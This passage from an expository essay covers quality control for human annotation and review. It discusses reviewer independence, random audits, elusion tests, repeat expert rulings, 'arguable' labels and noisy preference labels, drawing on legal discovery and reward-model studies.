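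The second reader should not see the first reader's answer. Barnett and Godjevac quote a warning from medical coding that people are more likely to approve a choice than to make it independently. Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026), in *JABER*, work out the consequences for quality control. Suppose a label has an 80% chance of being right, and two reviewers who are each 80% accurate approve it. If their judgments are independent, the probability that the label is right rises to 98%. If both would have approved it whether or not it was right, for example because they prefer long answers, the probability stays at 80%. More approvals of that kind add no information, so the supervisor should get a fresh label or ask someone with authority. In the researchers' simulations, a method that tracked possible shared bias reduced the combined cost of checks and errors by about 5% on average, compared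 with one that tracked accuracy and bias separately.

Barnett and Godjevac recommend giving reviewers prompt feedback so that supervisors have fewer mistakes to correct later. The advice is sensible, but they did not test it. Feedback can also spread a supervisor's own mistakes, and it makes reviewers' later judgments less independent. Supervisors should therefore compare the reviewers' markings before discussing them.

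Giving annotators better information while they judge may also help. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports a test in which the same annotators labeled three similar datasets. Their labels raised a reward model's average score by 0.4 points when they saw only the conversation and two answers, and by 3.2 points when they followed a full protocol and could use search engines and language models. But annotators who consult the same language model may repeat its mistakes.

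### Appeals and random audits

An interested party can find mistakes with little effort because it knows where it disagrees with the reviewers, but it has no reason to report mistakes that help it, as the TREC appeals showed. Developers can similarly use a model to challenge people's labels. Cecil and Freedman applied GPT-5 to an existing set of medical answers and sent medical experts some of the sections where its judgments differed from the published labels. The experts found errors in 78% of the sections that GPT-5 had flagged and the original annotators had passed. The experts used a broader definition of error, so the original annotators had not necessarily broken their own rules that often.

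Having an expert rule only on the items where a system and the answer key disagree also biases the system's measured accuracy. Suppose the system and the key are each wrong on 100 of 1,000 items, and 50 of those items are the same. They disagree on 100 items, and a faultless expert settles every one. The 50 shared mistakes remain in the key as correct answers, so the system appears to be 95% accurate when it is 90% accurate. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* (2019), a review of ways to evaluate medical tests without a perfect standard, warns against resolving only conflicting results for this reason.

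A random audit includes items that nobody has disputed. In the cost illustration, an expert could check 400 randomly chosen items on which the two reviewers agreed, for $4,000. The expert would find about 12 errors if the reviewers' mistakes were independent and about 29 if they shared the 5% misreading. Checking more of the items on which they disagreed would not show whether they shared it.

Oehrle (2011), in *Retrospective and Prospective Statistical Sampling in Legal Discovery*, argues that random samples are the only practical way to measure the quality of a large document production. A senior lawyer can't read a whole collection but can read a sample carefully. Oehrle gives an example of 800 sampled documents:

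| | Software: responsive | Software: nonresponsive |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyer: responsive | 80 | 40 |
| Lawyer: nonresponsive | 40 | 640 |

The software missed 40 of the 120 responsive documents in the sample, so its recall is 67%, with a 95% interval of roughly 58% to 75%. Those 40 are only 5% of the whole sample, but at that rate the software would miss about 40,000 responsive documents in a collection of 800,000.

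An audit also has to continue when the material changes. Oehrle describes a project at his former employer Cataphora, which classified documents for lawyers. A sample of about three million documents gave a recall above 95%. The company then received documents from other people and a slightly different definition of responsiveness, and recall on a new sample fell to about 50%. After several days of revision, recall on a third sample was 93%. Cataphora did not publish the underlying numbers, but the case suggests that a grader needs to be tested again before it is used on a new model's outputs.

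Lawyers often choose documents for quality checks by searching for known problem terms. Barnett and Godjevac point out that these searches can find mistakes but give no basis for estimating how many remain. They can also miss important documents that use unexpected language.

Even a random audit can mislead if the auditor wants a particular result. Lawyers often estimate recall with an elusion test, in which they sample the documents that a review left unread and count the relevant ones. The fewer they judge relevant, the higher the estimated recall. For one vaguely defined group of requests in the Irish case, two such tests gave recall of 98% and 100%. Harbison and colleagues explain that the vague definition let the auditors reject almost everything. For another group, the same kind of test gave recall of 67% with the original reviewers and 93% with different ones. A test that also sampled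 documents the reviewers had already seen gave 43%.

Two of the researchers, Grossman and Cormack, had designed a competing product, so they had an interest in these results. Still, it is easy in principle to prevent an auditor from favoring the review by being strict only about rejected items. The auditor can be given accepted and rejected items in one mixed batch, without the earlier markings.

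### Repeat rulings and an "arguable" label

An expert's rulings need checking too, since even Losey and Christman contradicted themselves. A supervisor can give the expert a sample of old items again some weeks later, without showing the earlier answers. If an expert is 95% accurate and each mistake is an independent slip, the two sets of rulings will match on 90.5% of yes-or-no items. But an expert who misunderstands the question in the same way each time can be perfectly consistent, so a second expert should rule on some of the items.

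In Cecil and Freedman's study, pairs of medical experts ruled on 114 of the disputed sections and agreed on 81% of them. Chance alone would produce almost exactly that rate, because the experts marked nearly all of the sections as errors. They judged only sections that someone had already flagged, which left little room for agreement above chance. To measure the experts' reliability, the researchers would have needed to mix in sections that nobody had flagged.

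An "arguable" label lets experts avoid giving a firm answer when reasonable people could disagree. Developers can then score a system on the clear items and report the arguable ones separately. But reviewers may not notice which items are arguable. Harbison and colleagues had pairs of barristers grade about 2,400 documents for each of three groups of requests, with "unsure" as one of four options. In one group, the pair disagreed about whether 551 documents were relevant, and in 87% of those cases neither barrister had chosen "unsure". The figure was 79% in the second group and 43% in the third.

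The label "arguable" works better if the supervisor applies it after comparing independent judgments, not only when a single reviewer is unsure. The supervisor should also track how often each expert uses it, since experts can use it to avoid difficult decisions or can disagree, as Grossman and Cormack did, about what counts as arguable.

### Choosing a remedy

If one reviewer accepts nearly everything that another does and many more items, they probably have different thresholds. The person in charge should rewrite the guidelines with examples from just above and just below the intended threshold, then have both reviewers mark new items. Neither reviewer would learn where the threshold is from a general instruction to be more careful.

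If lapses cause the disagreement, second readings are worth paying for. Chandar, Webber and Carterette (2013), in *Document Features Predicting Assessor Disagreement*, studied whether a program could choose the documents that most need one. They used news articles on 48 topics, with three people judging each article. The program ranked the articles by predicted disagreement, using features such as their vocabulary and how highly search systems had ranked them. The judges disagreed on 34% of the program's top 20 articles for each topic, compared with an average of 21.6% of all the articles for a topic.

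If reviewers reread 20 documents per topic, the program would therefore find about seven disputed ones, compared with four in a random sample. Documents that scored as easy to read caused more disagreement than hard ones, the opposite of what the researchers expected. Many of the disputed documents that scored as easy were transcripts of speeches and interviews, which had short sentences but wandered between subjects. The program predicts disagreement, not error, so it can't find a mistake that everyone makes. Its selections also can't replace a random sample for estimating how common errors are.

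On many questions of taste, reviewers hold different opinions and nobody has the authority to choose between them. In such cases, developers should keep each person's vote and report the split, to show whether an answer suits nearly all the reviewers or about half of them.

Automatic cleaning can remove evidence of real disagreement. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) reports an estimate that 39% of the labels in HH-RLHF, a large public collection of Anthropic's human preference data, are noisy. Anthropic's crowdworkers and researchers had often disagreed, so many of those labels may record sincere preferences. Before discarding flagged labels, a developer could give new judges a random sample of the flagged response pairs, along with some unflagged ones. If the new judges overwhelmingly reject the original choices, the labels are probably mistakes, but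 if they split, deleting the labels would make people look more certain than they are.
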